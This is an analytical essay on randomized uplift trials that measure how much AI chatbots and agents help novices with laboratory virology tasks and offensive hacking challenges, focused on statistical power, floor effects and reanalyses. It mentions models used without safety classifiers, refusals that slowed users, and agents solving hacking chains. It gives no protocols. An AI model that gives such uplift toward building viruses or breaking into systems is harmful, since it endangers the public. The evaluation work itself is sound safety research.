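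A nonsignificant interaction test also doesn't establish that uplift is the same across skill levels. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have enough power for these tests, so the results can give a false sense that an effect is consistent. In a safety trial, this could lead evaluators to assume that a small average uplift applies to everyone, including the few people with the skills to do the most harm.

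### Groups chosen after the results

Researchers who record many traits, such as age, degree, programming experience and past AI use, can split their participants in many ways, and some split will usually produce a striking result. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial with 15 interaction tests. If the treatment works equally well for everyone and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. The paper suggests examining only one or two subgroups, a rule of thumb it calls perhaps extreme.

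Researchers are most tempted to search for subgroups after a disappointing result. A team that found no uplift overall might find a large one among participants under 25, and a developer whose model gave a worrying uplift might find that it vanished among people without programming experience. Specifying the subgroups and the expected direction of the difference before the trial prevents researchers from choosing subgroups to suit the result they want. A surprising subgroup result found afterwards can still justify another trial, particularly if it suggests a danger.

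Medical researchers often ignore this advice. One survey cited in the CONSORT guide found that 91% of the subgroup analyses in surgical trials in leading journals were chosen after the fact.

One comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows how little these analyses can establish. They reported that Claude Opus 4, which became available halfway through the study, had no significant impact on the results, but only 11% of the 57 participants, about six people, used it. A comparison that small could reliably detect only a very large effect. The people who used the new model also chose to do so, so they may have been more curious than the others, or more stuck, and there is no matching group among the people working without AI to compare them with.

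## The Active Site laboratory trial: a null result with few successes

In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested what novices could make in a real laboratory, with or without AI models, whereas Zhang and colleagues' novices answered questions on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports no significant uplift on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

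Active Site ran the trial carefully, and it is the largest public trial of AI and laboratory work. But with only nine successes across both arms, it cannot distinguish a useless model from one that doubles a novice's chances of success. Most of the debate is therefore about what else the data can show.

### 156 hours in the laboratory

Participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for a total of 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

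All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to an arm, so the course cannot explain a difference between the arms. The statistician stratified participants by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, which made it easier to allocate laboratory space, but did not stratify them by skill.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus, which together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were pipetting, as a warm-up, and RNA quantification. Participants received goals, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Before the trial began, Active Site registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome.

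People in the AI arm could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. They also got new models as they were released, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. These upgrades did not bias the comparison, because both arms worked over the same weeks, but they make the estimand less clear. The trial estimated the effect of access to whatever models these companies offered that summer, mostly ones older than GPT-5.

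Active Site blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the control arm on the study devices and the network. Neither arm could ask other people for help online. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 control participants said they had used AI at least once and seven gave no answer, so contamination was probably slight.

Participants submitted samples under code numbers, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both arms before assessors tested them. The analysts wrote their code before they knew who was in which arm. Active Site lowered some pass marks, including the one for virus production after the trial had ended, but it did so before unblinding and so could not have chosen the changes to favour one arm. A small worry remains because the arms worked in separate rooms. This kept controls away from other people's chatbots, but any difference between the rooms would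 look like an effect of AI.

### Nine successes

The table gives the results for everyone randomly assigned, whether or not they stayed to the end.

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
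| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759, in a one-sided test.

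This result depended on a handful of people. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. With two more and two fewer, it would have been about 2. Active Site wrote in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

The interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. If the true success rate for novices without AI is 6.6%, the data are therefore compatible with a model that raises it to about 17%.

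That 17% is an outer limit, because it treats the control rate as known exactly. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%, and some of the high ratios in the interval reflect the possibility that the control group beat its true rate by chance. For example, true rates of 4% without AI and 10% with it would give a ratio of 2.5. The interval for the difference, which ends at 6.9 points, suggests a smaller upper limit of about 13.5% for the AI arm, which would still be double the control rate.

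The significance test, too, could detect only a large difference. With five successes among the controls, the AI arm would have needed 13 to reach significance, also a success rate of about 17%.

Active Site explained the low completion rate by saying that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. This is only roughly right, because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. Multiplying the control arm's three success rates gives 1.2%, or about one person, but five people in that arm completed all three tasks.

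### How the power calculation failed

Active Site had planned for far more successes. It based its sample size on pilot simulations of the three core tasks and aimed for 90% power with about 75 people per arm.

| Task | Without AI: planned | Without AI: observed | With AI: planned | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
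| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners' estimate for cell culture without AI was close to the actual result, but their estimates for the other two tasks were badly wrong. (The paper says novices did much better at cell culture than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with a planning figure of 53%.) The planners also expected AI to help most with molecular cloning, the one task where the AI arm did worse than the controls.

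Low success rates produce a floor effect. The next table shows what doubling the odds of success with a model would look like in a trial with 76 people per arm and a one-sided test.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Extra successes in the AI arm | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 13 | 68% |
| 18.8% (planned) | 31.7% | 10 | 58% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12.3% | 4 | 34% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1 or 2 | Under 20% |

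By this measure, the model is equally helpful in every row, but when the success rate is close to zero, its help produces so few extra successes that random variation can easily mask them. Active Site calculated that its trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, close to the figure here. If mid-2025 models doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would fail to detect the effect about two times in three.

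The planners had assumed an even larger effect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which nearly triples the odds. Active Site estimated that, at the observed control rate, the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds. The floor effect therefore moderately reduced the trial's power to detect the large effect its planners had assumed, and reduced its power to detect a smaller effect much more.

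More participants would have helped, but at these success rates, a trial needs a little over 300 people per arm to detect a doubling of the odds with 80% power, and far more to rule out smaller uplifts. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, put its cost at $1.9 million in the essay published by METR, though most of that was fixed costs. Active Site suggested larger pilot studies, to estimate the success rates more accurately beforehand, or a longer trial, so that more people have time to finish. A longer trial would also be more realistic, because an attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

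### What forecasters expected

Others, like the planners, expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

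Parry and colleagues concluded that AI had been less useful than expected, which is true of the gain in percentage points. The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 points, and the upper end of the trial's interval is 6.9. But the same forecasts imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, as are the ratios implied by the superforecasters' medians (2.0) and the virologists' (1.3). The trial shows that most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but is much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chance of success.

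After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. They had earlier estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right. The trial gave good evidence that few novices could do this work in eight weeks with the models of the time, which is somewhat reassuring even if the relative uplift remains unclear.

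### Cell culture and the people who stayed

Cell culture was the trial's most informative task because around half the controls succeeded, which left room for the AI arm to do better or worse. The AI arm's lead of 13.6 points just missed significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.059), and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Active Site did not correct for testing several tasks, which is defensible in a trial meant to detect danger. However, if the four secondary tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is up to about 19%.

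The AI arm also took fewer attempts, and its average time to success was about six days shorter (95% interval 1 to 11 days). This average includes people who never succeeded, counting them as having taken the whole trial. The six-day difference therefore combines faster work with the larger number of people in the AI arm who succeeded, although *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as people with AI succeeding six days faster.

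Active Site then repeated the analysis on the per-protocol set, the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this set, 51 of 64 people (79.7%) succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 (62.5%) without it, a risk ratio of 1.28, and the difference became significant (p = 0.025).

This analysis left out 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. Only two of those excluded from each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so leaving them out raised both arms' success rates and slightly widened the gap between them.

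AI could affect who keeps attending, so dropout could bias the uplift estimate in either direction. Similar numbers of people left each arm, which is mildly reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each one. People could also qualify for the per-protocol set by completing all five tasks early, so inclusion depended partly on success.

The result for all assigned participants is safer to quote, though p-values of 0.059 and 0.025 provide similar evidence. Either result makes a modest uplift in cell culture more likely than not, but doesn't establish it.

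### Pooling the tasks

Because the main outcome had so few successes, Active Site combined the data from all five tasks after the trial. This gave 150 successes in the AI arm and 129 in the control arm, compared with four and five on the main outcome.

It used a Bayesian hierarchical model. "Bayesian" means the model starts from a rough assumption about plausible effects and updates it with the data. "Hierarchical" means it estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls these estimates towards one another, most strongly for tasks with little data. The model also allowed for some participants being better than others at every task.

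For the core sequence, this model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range.) The observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate shifted from apparent harm to apparent benefit because the model also used results from tasks where the AI arm did better. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the model predicted a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That upper limit matches the one for the main outcome only by coincidence.

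Under the model, AI has an 85.5% probability of helping with such a task and about a one in seven chance of having no effect or making things worse.

That number depends on several choices. Active Site decided to pool the tasks after seeing that successes were scarce, and it compared four statistical models before choosing one. The choice of model probably mattered little, because all four gave broadly similar pooled results and Active Site used a standard measure of predictive accuracy to choose. The decision to pool matters more, because it assumes that AI's help with one task is evidence about its help with another. That is doubtful here, since the AI models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got molecular cloning wrong.

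Five tasks are also a weak basis for a claim about a "typical" task. They provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, so the width of the interval depends partly on the initial assumptions.

The paper presents the upper limit as ruling out effects above about 2.6 times. Active Site set no equivalence margin for judging whether that limit is reassuring, because it designed the trial to detect uplift, not to rule it out. A model that multiplied a novice's chances of success by 2.5 would worry most risk assessors. The pooled estimate is best read as a reasonable guess that the models helped a little, and as a better guide than 0.79 to the likely direction of the effect.

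### Counting steps

Active Site also measured how far people got in each task, using one intermediate milestone per task that it had registered before the trial. The AI arm did better on the milestones for cell culture (75.3% against 64.5%), molecular cloning (28.6% against 23.7%) and RNA quantification (18.2% against 9.2%), and about the same on virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

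An exploratory analysis then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, from starting the task to completing it. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The steps are not independent, just as OpenAI's five tasks were not in Marcus's analysis, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. If AI access only led ten more people to start a task, the AI arm could still lead at every later step.

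A statistical model that accounts for this ordering put the probability that people with AI got further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that AI helped, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might also finish in sixteen.

But the model summarises each task with a single odds ratio, as though AI improved the odds of passing every step by the same factor. In molecular cloning, the AI arm was ahead until the last step and then finished behind. The early lead raises the odds ratio for the whole task, which obscures the AI arm's worse final result.

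The steps also did not always build on one another. In virus production, 14 people in the AI arm met the final standard, but only ten met the supposedly easier milestone, which measured something different. Some early steps required very little, such as reporting that one had started or ordering any materials, even the wrong ones.

The 1.4-fold estimate is for the chance of completing a task, but *From Protocol to Pipette* conflates the two later analyses and describes the estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The step analysis produced odds ratios, and its clearest finding is that AI helped people get started.

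### How people used the models

The trial lasted eight weeks, which is long enough for both learning and novelty effects. Between the second week and the last, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The falling ratings could mean that early excitement wore off or that people had learned how often the advice was wrong. They could also reflect a move to harder tasks, but Active Site thought this unlikely because the two arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout. In any case, the ratings measure opinion and not uplift, as in Meta's hacking trial.

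The trial can't show whether uplift grew as people practised with the models. Active Site released the tasks at different times, so a change in uplift over the weeks could come from practice or from differences between the tasks.

According to the paper, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might be the quickest way to get help with it. Righetti cites this in the essay published by METR as a sign that many people are slow to learn how to use AI. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of the trial, takes it to mean that the participants did not know what the tools could do. Neither mentions that the count covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Active Site could not export files from Claude, so some of that 40% may have uploaded images there.

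Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text). Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, in the statistical sense, and neither did those who uploaded more images. Active Site took this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of AI use and success.

This is weak evidence, because the estimate is imprecise. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link is possible. The trial also didn't assign participants to use the models more or less, and those who were stuck probably asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. Testing whether skilled use matters requires randomly assigning participants to different amounts of training. A four-hour introduction is at the low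 end of what a determined attacker might manage.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* also objects that participants earned an hourly wage, so they may have been less motivated than someone who badly wants to succeed. They also received a bonus for completing the protocol, but it appears to have rewarded finishing the trial rather than succeeding at the tasks. Low motivation would lower success rates in both arms and make the floor effect worse. The critique further objects that real attackers could post on forums or email a professor, and it proposes giving both arms every realistic tool so that they differ only in AI. That would make the trial more realistic, but it might well reduce the uplift, because people who can ask an expert have less need of a chatbot.

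### Wrong advice before the bench

One explanation for why the AI arm did no better at molecular cloning is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words. If so, novices would still fail in the lab even if a chatbot gave them perfect advice. *From Protocol to Pipette* interprets the trial this way and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

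Active Site's data seemed to support that. Before doing any laboratory work on this task, people had to choose the right materials from a larger set, which they could do entirely on a computer. By Active Site's count, 60 people in the AI arm ordered materials and 56 of them ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed at the task.

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had ordered several options, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. They redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

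| AI arm, molecular cloning | Active Site's count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right materials and a suitable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Successes as a share of the row above | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

Of the 60 people who ordered materials, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, however good their lab technique. The models' bad advice therefore accounts for part of the null result, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also responded badly to poorly worded questions, the kind novices ask.

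The recount also weakens the step analysis, because the step for ordering the correct materials included people who had ordered the wrong ones as well.

These mistakes probably affected the main outcome. Fourteen people in the AI arm succeeded at virus production, which required succeeding at cell culture first, but only four completed all three core tasks. The other ten must have failed only at molecular cloning, as did four people in the control arm. If all of these people in both arms had succeeded at cloning, the AI arm would have finished with 14 successes against nine, instead of four against five. We don't know how many of the ten failed because of bad advice, but which arm had more successes depended on cloning, the task where the advice was worst.

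A hands-on barrier remains in the reanalysis, since most people failed even with a workable plan. But more than half of the controls succeeded at cell culture using only the internet, which fits the argument by Jia and colleagues that novices can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. How much of the barrier is physical seems to depend heavily on the task.

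### Why 12 out of 29 is not a measure of uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues were right to say only that success at the bench "could be as high as 41%", because the 29 people with a workable plan are not a random sample of the AI arm. They had recognised good advice or found the answer elsewhere, so they were probably more careful or more capable than the other 31, and those qualities would also help them at the bench. If the other 31 had been given a correct plan, probably fewer than 41% of them would have succeeded.

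Comparing this percentage with the control arm's would also be a mistake. AI may change who reaches a later stage, so random assignment does not make the people who reach it comparable across arms.

This can be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical trial has 40 careful people and 40 careless people in each arm. Among those with a workable plan, careful people succeed at the bench half the time and careless people a quarter of the time, with or without AI. The AI helps only with planning, and it helps careless people most.

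| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people with a workable plan | 20 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Careless people with a workable plan | 4 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Successes among the careful | 10 | 12 |
| Successes among the careless | 1 | 4 |
| Successes among everyone assigned | 11 of 80 (14%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Successes among those with a workable plan | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

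AI raises the number of successes by nearly half, but among people with a workable plan, the success rate is lower in the AI arm. A researcher who looked only at those people might conclude that chatbots make people worse at lab work. The rate is lower because AI helped careless people get a workable plan when they would not otherwise have had one, and they succeeded less often at the bench.

The same problem affects the comparison of virus production. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt it, and more had succeeded in the AI arm. Among those eligible, 14 of 53 (26%) succeeded with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it. If AI helped some weaker participants through cell culture, this comparison understates its value for virus production. Active Site avoided the problem in its registered analyses by counting everyone assigned to each arm, including people who never attempted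 the task.

The 41% is still useful for guessing what better models might do. Of the 60 people who ordered materials, 31 had bad plans. If those 31 had had workable plans and done as well as the other 29, about 25 people in the AI arm (32%) would have succeeded at molecular cloning, compared with 18% of the controls. If they had done half as well, about 18 people (24%) would have succeeded. Both figures are guesses about a model that nobody tested in this laboratory. Months before the reanalysis appeared, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat with newer models.

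## The RAND and UK AI Security Institute hacking trial, and the agents that followed

Novices in Active Site's laboratory had to do the work by hand, even when a chatbot advised them. Hacking happens on a computer, so an AI system can in principle do all of it. This difference matters a great deal for the trial RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026.

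RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. The uplift was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder tasks, with or without a chatbot. Four weeks later, RAND reported that newer AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only giving advice, had solved each of the same tasks in under an hour.

### 157 people and three attack chains

AISI wanted to know how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. RAND recruited 157 participants in several skill tiers, from novices to "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half, chosen at random, had access to AI, and the other half worked without it. Because each person worked in only one condition, the effect of doing one condition second, which undermined Meta's 2024 trial, cannot explain a difference between the groups.

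The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system and prove it by finding a hidden piece of text. They covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. RAND arranged the tasks into three attack chains, each a series of questions following an attack from start to finish, so it could measure partial progress as well as full completion. Participants had eight hours.

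The AI arm used chatbots based on leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimate is therefore an average over chatbots of different strength, and it includes the effect of their safeguards. Half of the AI arm had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people (about 16 of the roughly 78 with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals therefore probably slowed the arm somewhat but did not stop most of its members.

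### An 18-point gain on the easiest chain

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND suggested that the larger gain for novices might reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most, but called the evidence limited.

The next table shows roughly how limited. The uplifts are RAND's, but the group sizes and the success rates without AI are assumptions.

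| Group | People per arm | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 39 | 20% | 38% | 18 (−2 to 38) |
| Technical participants | 39 | 40% | 45% | 5 (−17 to 27) |
| Everyone | 78 | 30% | 41.5% | 11.5 (−3 to 26) |
| Novices' uplift minus technical participants' uplift | – | – | – | 13 (−16 to 42) |

On these assumptions, the novices' result is compatible with both no uplift and a rise from 20% to 58%. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker, as subgroup comparisons usually are, and the technical participants could easily have gained more.

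The confidence interval for novices depends on how many succeeded without AI. If only 5% did, an 18-point gain would be borderline significant. But if the true uplift was 18 points from a starting rate of 20%, a trial with 39 novices per arm would detect it only a little over 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 200 novices in total. With 39 per arm, the trial would have 80% power only if the true uplift was nearly 30 points.

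So the results on the easiest chain give some evidence that the chatbots of 2025 helped novices, without giving good evidence against it.

### What the harder chains could exclude

The harder chains had a severe floor effect. If all 157 participants attempted one and nobody finished it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −5 to +5 percentage points. For novices alone, with 39 in each arm, it would run from about −9 to +9.

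The trial could therefore exclude a large absolute uplift on these chains, because RAND would have seen it if a chatbot had enabled a third of its users to complete one. This is useful evidence about what people could do in eight hours with the chatbots they had.

This result is nearly useless as evidence about relative uplift. With two successes in one arm and one in the other, the interval for the risk ratio would run from about 0.2 to 22. Even if a model raised a novice's chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, an arm of 78 novices would have no successes about 46% of the time. Such an increase could matter outside the trial, because many more than 78 people might try.

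RAND recommended that future studies concentrate on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly increase successful attacks. This is a sensible way to avoid the floor effect. If a person fails at the first of five steps, researchers can't tell whether AI would have helped with the fourth, but they can test the fourth step separately by giving everyone the results of the first three.

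### Getting started or getting further

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND called this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, rather than simply making them better at every step.

AI can raise the share of novices who finish just by helping them past the first question. Suppose that without AI, half of novices get past the first question and 40% of those finish, so 20% finish overall. If AI gets 95% past the first question and doesn't help after that, 38% finish, an uplift of 18 points. The same 38% would finish if AI didn't help with the first question but raised the later completion rate from 40% to 76%.

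These explanations have different implications for security. A determined attacker doesn't need a chatbot to stay motivated, so if AI helped by keeping bored or discouraged participants going, it would help that attacker less. But if AI teaches beginners enough to get started, it could increase the number of attackers. RAND took this possibility seriously and advised AI companies to avoid enabling would-be attackers.

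Control participants who felt disadvantaged may also have given up early, which would look like onboarding uplift. Measuring how long people kept trying would help distinguish discouragement from lack of skill.

RAND also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times faster for technical participants, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so they compare different kinds of people across the AI and non-AI arms. If AI helped some slow novices finish just before the deadline, their long times would raise the AI arm's average and hide part of the benefit.

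### The same challenges, with agents

In the follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model write and run commands on a computer. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person intervened only when a process stopped responding.

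| | Human trial | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | Solved |
| Cost of using the models | Not comparable | Under $20 for all challenges |
| Randomly assigned comparison | Yes | No |

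Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do hacking tasks that had defeated both novices and technical users. The agents' success makes this inference plausible, but no novice ran the agents. The researchers who ran them knew the challenges and could recognise a stalled process, whereas a beginner might have waited for hours or given up.

At least three things changed between the studies. The models were newer, they could act on the computer directly, and they did the task without a human participant. Comparing the studies cannot show how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers could randomly assign novices to an older model as a chatbot, the same model as an agent, or a newer model as an agent.

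The runs may also have affected one another. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. Sperisen and colleagues treated this as a warning that attackers could exploit systems whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Because of this carryover, the later model's time and cost also do not show what it would have needed on a clean system, so each run should begin with a fresh copy of the target.

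Solving a challenge once also doesn't show how reliably an agent can solve it. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. But an attacker who can retry for a few dollars doesn't need a reliable agent.

None of these limits makes the human trial a good guide to the risk in mid-2026. A trial that tests the claim directly would still be useful, and it could be small. If 20 novices worked with an agent and 20 worked without AI, five successes in the agent group and none in the other would be statistically significant. A large uplift is easy to detect when almost nobody succeeds without AI, although a modest one is very hard to detect.

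### When the user is the bottleneck

In Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. In hacking, where an agent can do the whole task, the measured uplift can fall even further short of what the model could provide.

A simple calculation shows how far. Let *c* be the success rate without AI, *a* the success rate of an agent working alone, and *d* the share of participants who hand it the whole task. If the others get no benefit from it:

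uplift = *d* × (*a* − *c*)

With *c* = 20% and *a* = 95%, an uplift of 18 points requires only 24% of participants to delegate everything. The model could have provided 75 points if all of them had. A trial would measure 18 points, and that figure would rise as people learned to delegate, even if the model never changed.

There is some direct evidence that users limit what models achieve. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants, 34 of them undergraduates, in a 24-hour university hacking contest. All had an AI assistant. Their poor prompts and failure to provide enough context limited their results more often than the models' reasoning did. As the contest went on, teams handed larger parts of the work to the AI.

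Tang and colleagues also tested four autonomous agent designs, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 newly written challenges. The best of the 12 combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96 to run. Picking the best of 12 after the contest overstates how well a team could expect an agent to do, because teams have to choose their tools beforehand and performance varied sharply between designs. Still, anyone who chose the right combination could have had an agent that scored this well.

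Participants complained about flawed reasoning, invented facts and refusals, and ended the trial expecting less from AI. The autonomous agents did not run into these problems, so some may have come from how people used the assistant. This also makes refusals in the RAND trial harder to interpret. Refusals depend partly on the request, so a more skilled user, or an agent writing its own prompts, might have been refused less often.

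Skill with AI may also matter as much as skill at hacking. In the contest, people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI got competitive scores, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small and participants rated their own skills, so the result is not firm, but it is a reason to measure participants' AI skill and stratify by it.

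A person working with an AI agent can do better than the agent alone, which the formula above does not allow for. In *Beyond Automation*, testers with an AI agent had eight hours to look for weaknesses in a simulated company network. They found more weaknesses than testers without one, and more of them found weaknesses in the network's internal systems. The same agent, working alone with the same time limit, never got a foothold on an internal machine.

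That agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely interrupted authorised tests with refusals. It ran alone only once, and a single failure is compatible with almost any success rate below 100%. The top individual score went to someone without AI. The participants with AI intervened 1,131 times in total, or about 57 times each, and some interventions redirected the agent towards a more productive line of attack. A stronger agent might have needed fewer of them.

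Testing an agent alone is therefore a useful addition to a human trial, but not a replacement for one. If the agent outperforms the people using it, the measured uplift understates what they could get by delegating the task. A test of the agent alone understates the danger if people using it do better than it does by itself. Researchers need the unassisted arm in either case to calculate uplift.

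Agents could also change which group appears to benefit most. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time alone and technical people 40%, and both reach 95% by handing the task to an agent. The uplift would be 90 percentage points for novices and 55 for technical people. That difference would come entirely from their success rates without the agent, and both groups would be equally dangerous on this task once they had it.

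### How quickly a result expires

The newest chatbots in the RAND trial dated from August 2025, nearly ten months before publication. AISI measures progress in hacking by models' time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete at a given level of reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would have grown about fourfold between August 2025 and the trial's publication. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would still have more than doubled.

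The effect of a fourfold longer horizon on uplift depends on how close the original models came to completing a chain, and need not be fourfold. If they fell just short, a small improvement could take the success rate from almost zero to almost one, but several doublings might make no detectable difference in the trial if they fell far short.

Refusals like those that slowed RAND's participants also offer only temporary protection, because downloadable models eventually match closed ones and people can modify them to remove the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best downloadable models now perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. With a seven-month gap, a downloadable equivalent of an August 2025 model would have existed by March 2026, two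 months before the trial's results came out.

A finding of uplift is likely to stay true for longer than a finding of no uplift. If a 2025 model helped novices break into a system, its successors probably can too, unless their safeguards improve or the system's owners fix the flaws. But later models might provide uplift even if the 2025 model didn't, so any claim based on a null result should give the date and the model names in its first sentence.

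One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they would use a model a few years after its release. The RAND trial addressed current use, but a decision to release a model or publish its weights depends heavily on how well people would use it later.

Repeating a human trial for each new model is rarely practical, because it means recruiting new people. Running an agent on the old tasks takes few resources, as RAND showed, and can warn that a trial's result is out of date. Once an agent alone solves tasks that people with chatbots could not, the old null result is no longer reassuring about current models. This check would miss a model that fails alone but helps people a lot, as happened with the penetration testers.

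Models can also change during a trial. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that what appeared to be the same model had started refusing more requests after an update. The team no longer had access to the old version. The practitioner said that unnoticed updates over a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

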